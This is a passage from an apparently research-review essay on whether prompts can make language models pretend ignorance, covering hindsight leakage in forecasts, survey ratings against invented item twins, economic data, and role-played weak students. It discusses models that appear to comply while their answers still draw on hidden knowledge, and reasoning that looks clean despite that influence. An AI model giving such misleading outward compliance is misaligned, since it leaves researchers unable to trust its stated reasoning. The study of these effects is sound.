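In the other single-answer task, which has 1,757 items, the model must forecast the share price of a large American technology company one year ahead. A forecast within 3% of the real price counts as a leak. In one case, Claude gave Apple's price to the cent. An explicit instruction not to use later information cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 86.6% to 7.2%, but Claude's only from 86.6% to 43.9%.

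The 3% rule can miss hindsight. In late 2021, an Amazon share cost more than $3,000, and in June 2022 Amazon split each share into twenty. Anyone who didn't know about the split would have forecast a price in the thousands. A forecast of $150 would suggest that the model knew about it, even if the forecast was too far from the real price to count as a leak. Because of the split, the question about Amazon's share price is indirect as well as direct.

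It could also explain why the explicit instruction increased the average gap between GPT-4o's forecasts and those of human analysts from 72 to 491. If GPT-4o had started to forecast at the old scale, it would have been simulating ignorance better even though the gap grew. Liu and colleagues don't break the figure down in a way that would show whether this happened.

In the remaining tasks, the model writes lists. In 630 items, it gives five facts about a topic from before a given year, and leakage was between 10% and 24% under every prompt. In another 98, it names notable computer science papers published in a given year before a cutoff date. With the explicit instruction, 86.1% of GPT-4o's lists contained at least one paper published after the cutoff.

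This figure overstates the problem, because a list usually has five or six titles and a single late paper makes the whole list count as a failure. On average, 33.7% of the titles in a list were late. Still, GPT-4o did only somewhat better than a model that knew the year of every paper but not the month, which would get about half of them wrong with a mid-year cutoff.

Liu and colleagues also asked models to check their own answers for later information. This reduced Claude's leakage on the date questions to between 2.7% and 4.2%, but it worked less well on lists. With a cutoff of July 2018, a model listed the BERT paper, which came out in October 2018, and then reported no leak. With a cutoff at the end of 2011, a model wrote that Facebook went public in May 2012. Its corrected version still said that Facebook's "successful 2012 IPO raised $16 billion".

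Newer models still leak. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, repeated the date questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found average leakage of 22.3%, 20.5% and 42.0%, respectively. When the pretended date was one day before the event, all three leaked 44% to 50% of the time. When it was thirty days before, GPT-5.4 and Claude leaked 7.2% and 5.2% of the time, while Gemini still leaked 40.5% of the time.

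They also found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" works better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that the instruction works better before the question than after it. They conclude that a prompt leaves a model "conditioned, not verified". The prompt makes some answers more likely but doesn't add a step that checks each fact against the date.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The date questions in *ExAnte* take the form "What was the exact date when...", which presupposes that the event has already happened. A user who says "assume today is" and then asks such a question might well want the date. The explicit wording removes that ambiguity, so part of its advantage may come from making the request clearer.

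### What an indirect question demands

To withhold the date of the Costa Concordia grounding, a model only needs to check that 13 January 2012 is later than the pretended date. This check doesn't work for the Tokyo Olympics, because both 2020 and 2021 are later than a cutoff of 2018. The model would have to detect that the answer "2021" depends on the postponement, place the postponement in 2020, and return to the original schedule. It would also have to keep the rest of its information about the Games, such as the host city and the four-year cycle.

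A fixed list of forbidden facts wouldn't solve the problem, because the same fact can be legitimate evidence under one cutoff and a violation under another (Zhang and Stadie, 2026, *TEMPO*).

Editing facts in language models raises a similar difficulty. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) point out that if Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence change too. They tested 5,000 such edits and found that changing the model's weights often misses these consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, but still left much room for improvement.

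A prompted cutoff is harder for a model to follow than a prompt that supplies a new fact. The cutoff rules out everything after a date, and the model has to work out what that includes and what else depends on it. The pandemic alone changed the right answers to questions about tennis, school exams and airline revenue.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) describes two conflicting demands on the model, which has to override one stored fact and keep using others. One example is the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The premise doesn't mention the tower, so the model has to recall that the tower is in Paris before it can tell that the premise matters. The connection is easier to see when the question asks what language people would speak in Paris if the city were in Spain.

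In a separate test, Yamin and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 got at least 90% right when the premise agreed with their stored knowledge, but fell to nearly 50%, the rate for guessing, when the premise contradicted it. More recent models may do better. But these prompts specified exactly which fact to change, unlike an instruction to pretend that knowledge ends at a certain date.

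On the selection view, though, a model that writes as someone in 2018 doesn't need to trace what depends on the pandemic, because nobody in 2018 would have said 2021. On this view, the extra steps matter only if the model starts from what it knows now and then tries to correct it. The self-recall result gives this some support, since one sentence about the cutoff, with no analysis of the question, raised GPT-4o's strict score on indirect items by 14 points. However, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* also found that models trained to reason before answering did much better on these items, which fits the idea that working through the steps helps.

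### Testing how far wording can go

Each improved prompt shows that at least that much success is possible, but however many prompts fail, another might still work. Comparing the prompted model with one that actually lacks the knowledge would be more informative.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, compared forecasts on 1,942 questions with outcomes from before the models' training cutoffs and 827 with outcomes from after them. They split each written justification into claims and reran the model with different combinations of claims to measure how much each one moved the forecast. They then calculated the share of the total influence that came from claims using information from after the pretended date.

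With only a date instruction, that share was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions whose outcomes the models could not know, it was 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%. These last figures come from invented claims that happen to have late dates, so even a perfect prompt probably wouldn't bring the share to zero. But the method checks only what a model writes, so it would miss what Li and colleagues call surface compliance.

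A test of indirect questions could use a similar control. Researchers would write a direct and an indirect question about each event in the same format. They would also include pretended cutoffs after the event, so that a model couldn't succeed by always giving the older answer. They would tune the prompt on some events and test it on others, and give the same questions to several models whose training really ended before those events.

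Suppose that, with the best prompt, the instructed model's answers to new indirect questions differed from the ignorant models' answers no more than the ignorant models' answers differ from one another. Poor wording would then have been the main obstacle. If the instructed model's answers came that close on direct questions but stayed much further away on indirect ones, across many prompts and several models, further work on wording would be unlikely to help. Testing the ignorant models would also show what score is achievable. They might not choose Morocco for the 2015 tournament either, in which case GPT-4o's 66.4% could be closer to the best possible score than it appears.

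## Whether unmentioned knowledge still shapes the answer

A model that answers "2021" to the Tokyo question has clearly broken a 2018 cutoff. A probability of 4% or a rating of five out of seven is harder to judge, because the number doesn't show what knowledge the model used to produce it. To detect surface compliance in these cases, researchers have to compare the answers with a stand-in for true ignorance, such as forecasts of events the model has never read about or ratings of products that don't exist.

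### Forecasts on either side of the training cutoff

Li and colleagues asked nine models 477 yes-or-no questions (their paper also gives the number as 470) from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 201 of them, the outcome came before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model had probably read it. For the other 276, the outcome came after January 2025, the latest cutoff.

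The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which is earlier than any of the outcomes. If this made them ignorant, and the two sets were equally hard, they should have had about the same Brier scores on both. In fact they did much better on the earlier set. The instruction did make their forecasts there worse, as it should, but only about half as much worse as true ignorance would have. As a formula,

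share of gap closed = (score with instruction − score without) ÷ (score on unknown outcomes − score without)

where the scores with and without the instruction are for the earlier set. The average was 48%. For business questions it was 91%, which left a gap of only 0.010 in the Brier score. For politics and geopolitics it was 33%, which left 0.111. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily covered events are harder to suppress.

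The paper reports the scores behind the 48% inconsistently. A table comparing the models with human forecasters lists the models' score as 0.11 under the instruction and 0.24 on unknown outcomes, a gap of 0.13. But the remaining gaps reported elsewhere in the paper average about 0.07 over the nine models, and the opening figure shows 0.11 as the score without any instruction. The table's 0.11 is probably mislabelled. If so, the instruction raised the models' score from 0.11 to about 0.17, compared with 0.24 when they truly didn't know the outcome. That closes 0.06 of the 0.13 gap, or 46%, which is close to the reported 48%.

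The opening figure doesn't fit either. It gives 0.13 with the instruction and 0.26 for true ignorance, which would mean the instruction closed only 13% of the gap. My best estimate of the remaining gap from these numbers is about 0.07, roughly half of what the human comparison implies.

Li and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning before giving a probability. GPT-4o checked the reasoning on the earlier questions for information nobody could have had by the pretended date, and found none in more than 98% of cases. The average gap was still about 0.08, slightly larger than when the models answered directly, so the forecasts leaked later knowledge that seldom appeared in the reasoning.

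Unmentioned knowledge may have shaped the ceasefire forecast from the first section. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a lasting ceasefire within a year is relatively rare and that a rough anchor might be 10% to 20%, but it answered 4%. The state of the war at the start of 2023 could justify going lower, but so could knowing that the fighting continued, and we can't tell from the text which the model relied on.

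In another of the paper's examples, the leaked knowledge appears in the answer itself. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. They ratified Finland's membership in March 2023. An audit can catch leaks like this, and GPT-4o's verdicts on cutoff violations matched human annotators' verdicts in 94% of a sample of 36. But an audit that looks for later facts can't catch a probability that is lower than the stated reasons support.

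### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap would mean little if the later questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues scored the forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. The scores were 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Because people had no hindsight on either set, the similar scores suggest that the questions were about equally hard to forecast at the time.

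However, the models always had to forecast from January 2023. The earlier outcomes came within about 16 months of that date and the later ones more than two years after it. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the later set, because it would be forecasting further ahead. For example, it is harder to predict how often countries will sign the Artemis Accords in June 2025 from January 2023 than from the spring of 2025. The human scores don't account for this, because people made their forecasts soon after each question opened.

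Comparing two models on the same questions controls for question difficulty. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covers most or all of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could know about, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 isn't a better forecaster in general. Each model's score also got abruptly worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. If harder questions were the cause, both models should have got worse at the same time.

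This part of the paper also has problems that make the size of the leak uncertain. It gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as both December 2024 and January 2025. Its rule for dividing the questions leaves those from late 2024 out of both sets, and it doesn't report how many there were. It also treats a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon as an unknown outcome for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the model's reasoning cites a report from 25 November 2024, two days before the ceasefire began. Still, it is hard to explain the jumps at two different dates without a leak.

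### Real items and invented twins

A survey rating has no correct answer to compare it with, unlike a forecast, which eventually has an outcome. Lee and colleagues therefore paired each real item with an invented counterpart, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk.

The real items were obscure supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations, each with a clearly favourable or clearly unfavourable documented record. A language model from outside the tested families and a word-generating program produced 1,158 candidate twins, and the researchers discarded 697 because at least one tested model claimed to recognise them. This left 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable items with a twin. Five models from OpenAI and Google produced 145,560 ratings while playing 18 uninformed personas, expert personas, or no persona as a control.

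Personas described as uninformed still said they recognised 14.3% of the favourable real items, though none of the twins. Explicitly stating that the persona had never heard of the item worked much better. In a separate check on 24 items, this produced the 96 denials out of 96 mentioned earlier from each of two models.

Even with that sentence in place, the favourable real items still scored 0.324 points higher than their twins, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.243 to 0.407. The difference was positive for all five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twin. This difference is small compared with the effect of using the knowledge openly, since expert personas rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones.

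The unfavourable items seem at first to show no leakage. Their average difference was only +0.077, and the confidence interval includes zero. But two influences can work against each other here. A real name may seem more familiar or more plausible than an invented one, which would raise the rating whatever the item's record. Knowledge of the record itself would raise the rating of a good item and lower that of a bad one. Write *d*₊ for the real item's advantage over its twin among favourable items, and *d*₋ for the same among unfavourable ones. Then

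*F* = (*d*₊ + *d*₋) ÷ 2 and *S* = (*d*₊ − *d*₋) ÷ 2

where *F* captures what raises both groups alike and *S* captures what follows the record.

One question about household chemicals was how safe the item is to use around the home. Personas who had supposedly never heard of these chemicals rated the favourable ones 0.285 points safer than their invented twins and the hazardous ones 0.565 points less safe. *F*, the average of these two differences, is −0.140, and *S*, half the gap between them, is +0.425.

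| | Favourable items (*d*₊) | Unfavourable items (*d*₋) | *F* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| All six areas | +0.324 | +0.077 | +0.20 | +0.12 |

Brands show the opposite pattern. When asked how likely it was to buy from a company, the persona rated even companies with a bad record above companies that don't exist. These two effects largely cancel in the average over all unfavourable items, which is +0.077. The 32 items in the two areas where the question came closest to the documented facts (household chemicals and food additives) averaged −0.359, the 32 brands and civic organisations averaged +0.438, and the remaining 26 items averaged about +0.17. A company that checked its simulated survey only against the overall average would conclude that bad records have no influence.

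Lee and colleagues divided the items this way only after seeing that the average was near zero, and the type of question varied along with the type of item, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Reading *F* as familiarity and *S* as knowledge of the record also assumes that familiarity has the same effect on both groups and that good and bad records have equally large effects.

The twins are the larger source of uncertainty. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", if only because "husk" is an English word. Lee and colleagues didn't test any people, so we don't know how much of the 0.324 would also appear among humans who know neither item. Names can also hint at quality. With no persona, the models rated twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than twins of unfavourable items, although no twin has a record. Each real item also had only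 one twin, and the screening removed only the names that a model reported recognising.

The result for hazardous chemicals is the hardest to explain by invented names looking fake. If that were the only effect, the real chemicals should have scored higher than their invented twins, but they scored lower. Stored knowledge of the hazards is a simpler explanation for the lower scores than the possibility that the real names sound more dangerous.

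### Economic data with known release dates

Governments publish economic statistics on fixed days, so researchers can determine exactly which figures an analyst could have known on a given date. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assume that it was 5pm on a certain date and to name the latest month for which a given statistic was available. They asked this ten times per date for each of 13 monthly statistics, using dates that covered 60 weeks from January 2014. On 20.2% of days, the model usually named a month that hadn't been published yet for at least one statistic. No single statistic had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the overall rate was higher because the errors for different statistics fell on different days.

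Many of these errors seem to come from a vague memory of release dates. For a date in early January 2015, the model confidently treated the December unemployment figures as already published. These figures normally come out in the first week of the month, but that month they came out on the 9th. The model also gave outdated answers more often than premature ones. When a new prompt told it to name a month as soon as it was 51% sure, outdated answers about consumer prices almost disappeared, but premature ones increased and overall accuracy fell. So a prompt can shift the cutoff between what the model treats as known and unknown, but the cutoff can't be more precise than the model's memory of the dates.

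Later knowledge can also enter through the figures in an answer. When Crane and colleagues asked a model for the first published estimate of quarterly economic growth, the answers behaved like a mixture of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. If the government announced 2% and later revised it to 3%, the model's answer would typically be about 2.3%. The prompt didn't restrict the model to earlier knowledge, so these answers didn't violate any instruction. But if someone used such a model to imitate a past forecaster, the imitation would include information from later revisions.

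In a further test, the prompt did forbid using data from after the quarter in question. The researchers checked whether the model's errors were related to the next quarter's surprise, meaning the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. A model that followed the instruction could not use that surprise in its estimate. A simple comparison found no relationship. After the researchers accounted for recent and expected growth, a surprise one percentage point higher was associated with an estimate for the current quarter about 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024 (leaving out 2020) and 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989. The relationship disappeared when they combined the two periods. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

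In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared pretended ignorance with something closer to true ignorance. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They later ran almost the same prompt with pretended dates from January 2019 to April 2024. The table shows how often the current-month estimates got the direction of change wrong, and how often a statistical model from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland did.

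| | Pretended dates before the training cutoff | Pretended dates after the cutoff | Live forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, wrong direction | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Cleveland Fed, wrong direction | 18% | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's squared error relative to Cleveland's | 2.2 times | 12.8 times | 7.3 times |

The last row exaggerates the decline. Inflation became much steadier, and the Cleveland model's squared error fell by almost 90%, which raises the ratio. GPT-4 Turbo's own squared error was lowest in the live forecasts. Accuracy in predicting the direction of change is better evidence, because the Cleveland model improved slightly while GPT-4 Turbo got much worse. GPT-4 Turbo's training cutoff is also uncertain, since OpenAI has given both April and December 2023.

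In the same study, the model appeared to comply with a prompt to pretend the date was in May 2021, but 17.5% of its forecasts put inflation in May 2022 at exactly 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.53%. The other 82.5% of forecasts gave different numbers, so a researcher who asked only once would probably have missed the leak.

### Stronger instructions and hidden names

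The position of an instruction can make a large difference. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for US growth figures and told it to act as if its knowledge ended at the close of 2010. When only the system prompt mentioned this cutoff, the model still answered for 50 of the 51 quarters after 2010, with an average error of 0.05 percentage points. No forecaster is that accurate, so the model must have been recalling the figures. It also put growth on the correct side of 2.5% in 98% of cases, compared with 40% after its real cutoff, though the 40% is based on only about six quarters.

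When the user's message repeated the cutoff, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters. For the other 13, its answer was on the correct side of 2.5% only 69% of the time, and its average error rose to 0.59 points. Almost all of that error came from overestimates, as we would expect from someone who assumed the faster growth of earlier decades would continue. The refusals were sensible too, because the prompt asked for a precise answer based on the model's knowledge. The paper's conclusion that such instructions fail therefore fits the first version of the prompt much better than the second.

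In another test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the daily closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and told it to use nothing it knew from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction. An error this small is possible without knowing the answer, because the index usually moves very little in a day and the instruction allowed the model to remember the previous close. When the researchers supplied the last two closes for days after the model's real cutoff, the average error was 0.64%. The direction of the daily change is stronger evidence that the model used the forbidden knowledge. GPT-4o got the direction right 69.6% of the time under the instruction, compared with 54.4% when it had the two closes but couldn't have known the answer.

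*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a way to test for leakage that doesn't require a model that lacks the knowledge or an outcome that is still unknown. The prompt gave a few economic statistics, asked for a forecast one year ahead, and told the model not to use any other knowledge from the last three years. One version gave the true date of the statistics, such as May 2005. The other gave the same statistics but said it was February 2030. A model that used only the statistics and its older knowledge should give the same spread of forecasts for both.

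None of the three open-weight models passed. One reply to the 2005 version, from Kimi K2, again shows why reading the explanation isn't enough. The model correctly forecast an American interest rate of 5.0% for May 2006, citing the central bank's habits in the 1990s. The argument is reasonable, and only a comparison with many replies to the 2030 version could show whether the date had influenced the number.

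Eliseev and Seleznev note that a model could fail for other reasons. It might associate 2030 with science fiction, or treat the stated date as the limit on its knowledge and overlook the earlier limit. They partly checked this by moving the limit to August 2025, close to the models' release, so the models had little later knowledge to leak. Changing the stated date then usually had a much smaller effect.

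A researcher can hide which company a document is about instead of asking the model to ignore what it knows about that company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results. GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It identified the company in 66% of the statements from large companies, 41% from medium-sized ones and 31% from small ones. It recognised the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from a text that still mentioned "design centers" and a change in the tax laws.

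Hiding names worked better on short texts. From a single headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for always guessing the company with the most headlines. Recognising a company doesn't prove that the model uses what it knows about the company's future. Given a month of headlines with the names removed, GPT-4o identified the company about as often when the headlines came from after its training cutoff as when they came from before it, so general knowledge of what companies do accounts for much of this ability. But once a model has recognised a company, whatever it remembers about later events can influence its answer.

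### What denials and clean explanations can show

A persona's denial that it knows an item shows that the prompt has kept the model from mentioning its knowledge, but the rating is a separate output, and nothing forces it to agree with the denial. Asking about knowledge is still useful because a persona that claims to know the item clearly isn't ignorant, and researchers can leave out its ratings. Lee and colleagues did this in the versions of their experiment without the explicit sentence. Among personas that denied knowing the item, favourable items still scored 0.391 points above their twins when the question about knowledge came before the rating, and 0.467 points when it came after.

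Clean reasoning is also weak evidence that a forecast doesn't rely on a stored outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's forecasts do rely on stored outcomes, and that visible leaks occur only in that half. If 98.5% of all the reasoning looks clean, as in the study by Li and colleagues, then so does 97% of the reasoning in that half. Clean reasoning would then lower the chance that a given forecast relies on a stored outcome from 50% to about 49%. A visible leak is much more informative because it shows that the model retrieved something it should have ignored, although the answer might have been the same without it.

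Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue more generally that if a model has seen the outcome, we can't infer from its answers under an instruction to ignore it what the model would have said without that knowledge. A good forecast could come from skill or memory, and a bad one could come from ignorance or from a model that remembers the outcome and imitates a worse forecaster. They present this as a proof, and it holds if we assume nothing about how models behave.

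In practice researchers always assume something, and the paper itself treats implausibly accurate answers as evidence of memory. Li and colleagues assume that their two sets of questions were about equally hard, and Lee and colleagues assume that the twins are fair substitutes. People can dispute and test these assumptions, as with the human forecasts on Metaculus. The argument still holds against claims that there is no leakage. An average error of 0.05 percentage points can establish leakage, but no single test of a model's answers can rule it out, because another prompt might still bring the knowledge out.

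*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tries to measure how memory influences a model's forecasts without removing the memory. The method uses a separate prompt to check whether the model recalls which way each outcome went, then tests whether its forecasts predict outcomes better where recall is more likely. If they do, memory is probably contributing, unless the remembered outcomes were also easier to predict.

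## Whether a skill can be suppressed as well as a fact

A model acting as if it had never heard of COVID-19 has to leave out one event and its consequences. A model playing a child who can't subtract properly has no single fact to leave out, and it must still do the arithmetic that the child can do.

To play Raphael, the simulated third-grader in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, a model has to get some subtractions wrong in a particular way and others right. Raphael is another pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so he should answer 315 to 325 − 30 and 150 to 120 − 70. But according to his profile he has also memorised every subtraction up to 20, so he should answer 9 to 18 − 9, even though his column rule would give 11. The model shows too much ability if it answers 295 to 325 − 30, and too little if it answers "I don't know" to 120 − 70.

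To play a pupil believably, a model must therefore score low, miss the questions that real pupils miss, give the same wrong answers, and keep a misconception until someone explains what is wrong with it. A prompt can produce one of these behaviors without the others.

### Asking for a typical ten-year-old

Balog and Bakken used a reading test with an unusually large set of answers from real children, 71,789 from 2,359 pupils in 80 Norwegian classes. Pupils in half of these classes averaged 68.7%, and all six models scored 27 to 30 points above that. Pupils in the other half averaged 66.1%, so the two groups of pupils differed far less from each other than from the models.

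They also compared the spread of scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.006 for the second group of pupils, between 0.634 and 0.773 for the models, and 0.518 for random guessing, so guessing matched the pupils' scores better than any model did. Guessers average 37.8%, about as far below the pupils' average as the models are above it. Guessing was the closer match mainly because guessers' scores vary with luck, whereas nearly every simulated pupil got nearly everything right.

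All 1,198 simulated pupils got the same key instruction, to "answer the question as a typical 10-11 year old student would". Real classes contain strong and weak readers, so the simulated pupils' scores would probably vary too little even if their average were right.

The word "typical" may also explain part of the high average. On most true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, roughly 70% to 80% of the pupils were right, so the typical answer was the correct one. A model that gave the most common answer to every question would follow the instruction literally and score far above the pupils' average. To match that average, it would have to give the less common answers about as often as the pupils do.

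Balog and Bakken tried a more explicit prompt on two of the models, describing a below-average reader who gets about two in three questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. The gap between Llama 3.3 70B's average and the pupils' barely changed, from 27.9 points to 27.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's gap fell from 28.5 points to 7.3, and its divergence fell from 0.713 to 0.106. Translating the original prompt into Norwegian changed neither model's average by more than 0.3 points. For one of the two models, therefore, much of the gap depended on the generic persona. However, a researcher can write the more explicit prompt only after finding out how real pupils score.

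Gemini's lower score also doesn't mean that it missed the questions that real pupils find hard. We can check this by ranking the questions by difficulty for the simulated pupils and for the real ones, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. Two halves of the real pupils had a correlation of 0.845 with each other. Gemini reached 0.320 with the explicit prompt, compared with 0.090 when Balog and Bakken turned its correct answers into wrong ones at random until the average matched. However, random guessing reached 0.319, because a guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but seldom ticks exactly the right boxes on a checkbox question, and pupils also find checkbox questions hardest. Gemini's mistakes therefore predicted what children find difficult no better than the question format did. Restricting how much of the text a model could use brought the scores closer than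 either prompt did.

### Describing a weak student in more detail

Short descriptions also worked poorly in another study. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to answer as a weak, average or strong student. The questions came from an American medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a college admission test. The instruction usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The weak-student prompt raised accuracy in 35 of the 84 combinations of model and test, and the largest fall was 5.5 points.

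Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that capable models "cannot unsee the correct answers". Their evidence doesn't quite establish this. They deliberately left a description of a weak student out of their prompts, so a model could have failed to lower its score because the prompt didn't indicate how far to lower it. Prompts that name a school grade are a little more specific but not reliable either. According to the review of earlier work in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), such prompts can change a model's performance, but some models do no better when playing older pupils than younger ones.

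Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave much fuller instructions. They first tried a single sentence about a student with above-average or below-average results, but the models produced identical answers for both. Their final prompt described a middle-school student who makes careless errors, second-guesses every step, counts on fingers and gets anxious. They also instructed the model to make realistic mistakes and label each with the difficulty it illustrated.

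They tested seven models on 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard school mathematics benchmark, and averaged the results of three runs. In one variation, the prompt also included a worked example of a weak student's answer. In another, the model checked how well its first answer fitted the student and then revised it. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, with an example | Weak student, after revision |
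|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

According to the paper's introduction, the typical drop without an example or revision is less than 5%, but only three of the seven models had drops that small. The other four lost between 12 and 29 points. Claude lost 72 points after revising its answers, so a prompt can greatly lower a score. Some models also score lower on chosen subjects in capability tests when a prompt tells them to.

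It is less clear what Claude's 27% represents. Senthil Kumar and colleagues were testing whether models follow unusual instructions, not whether they resemble real students, and they had no students to compare them with. The score was also unstable. When the prompt also described the student's racial background, Claude's score after revision rose from 27% to between 88% and 91% for each of three backgrounds, although the description of the student's mathematics had not changed.

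OpenAI's o1 imitated the manner of a weak student, but its weak and strong students were almost equally accurate. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the contrast between each model's two students from 1 to 3, giving o1 an average of 2.7 and itself 2.5. This resembles surface compliance in forecasting, because the working shows hesitation and slips but the final answer is still right.

Senthil Kumar and colleagues found that models often made a mistake and then corrected it, which they suggest is a result of training to reflect on errors. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it listed second-guessing as a difficulty and included a sample comment in which a student replaced one number with another. A model that writes "8? No, 9" is following that part of the prompt, but if no mistake ever reaches the final answer, it is still ignoring the instruction to make realistic mistakes.

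### Which questions and which wrong answers

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that role-play can capture what students find difficult. The study used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national US test, for which the government publishes the share of students who answered each correctly. Ten open-weight models each role-played classes of up to 300 students in grades 4, 8 and 12. Each student had one of four skill levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", and the prompt explained what students at that level can do.

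The simulated students at higher levels scored better, as they should have. For individual models, the correlation between simulated and real success rates on each question was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. Pooling the three best models raised it to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. When the researchers instead asked the models directly what percentage of students would get a question right, the correlation was close to zero.

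Giving the students different first names also helped, raising the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72 in classes of 50 played by Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Giving them all the same name made little difference. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why, but the result is another reason not to judge role-play by copies of one generic student.

However, a correlation doesn't show whether the simulated students' scores are at the right level overall. If a simulated class scored 20 points too high on every question, the correlation would still be perfect. Gemma 2 9B also gets only 72% of these questions right when it isn't role-playing, so some of its simulated students' wrong answers may be on questions it can't do. Those errors wouldn't show whether a prompt can suppress a skill.

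The simulated students were much worse at reproducing the real students' mistakes. Their most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Acquaye and colleagues give the chance rate as 25% for four-option questions, but only three of the options are wrong, so a random choice among them would match 33% of the time. The weakest models were therefore at about chance. Acquaye and colleagues accept that their method predicts whether students will get a question right much better than it predicts which wrong answer they will choose.

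A model can also give a pupil's wrong answer without making the mistake that leads to it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave a model a problem and a pupil's wrong answer, and asked it to reach that answer as a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake and never corrects it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the correct result, 10, and then added a step to turn it into the pupil's answer, 4. The model used the skill in full and changed only the result. The paper presents this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

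Simulated young children look more convincing, perhaps because their mistakes are so well known. In simulations by Milička and colleagues, older children did better than younger ones on tests of false belief. In one test, a puppet called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks the child where Maxi will look. Real three-year-olds often point to the drawer because they overlook that Maxi didn't see the move. Most children answer correctly from about age four.

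This test is easier to fail convincingly than a subtraction problem because it has one obvious wrong answer, and psychologists have written a great deal about the ages at which children give it. A model can use that research to decide what a three-year-old would say, without reasoning like one. In one version, the prompt had the model explain the research before the conversation began.

Another version began with about 100 lines of real conversation with a child of the right age and never stated the age. GPT-4 was most noticeably too accurate in this version, although on the selection view such natural text should have worked better than an instruction. The conversation may have been a weaker clue to the child's age than a number, but the result is a problem for the idea that a more natural context always selects a more ignorant speaker.

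### Keeping a misconception through a lesson

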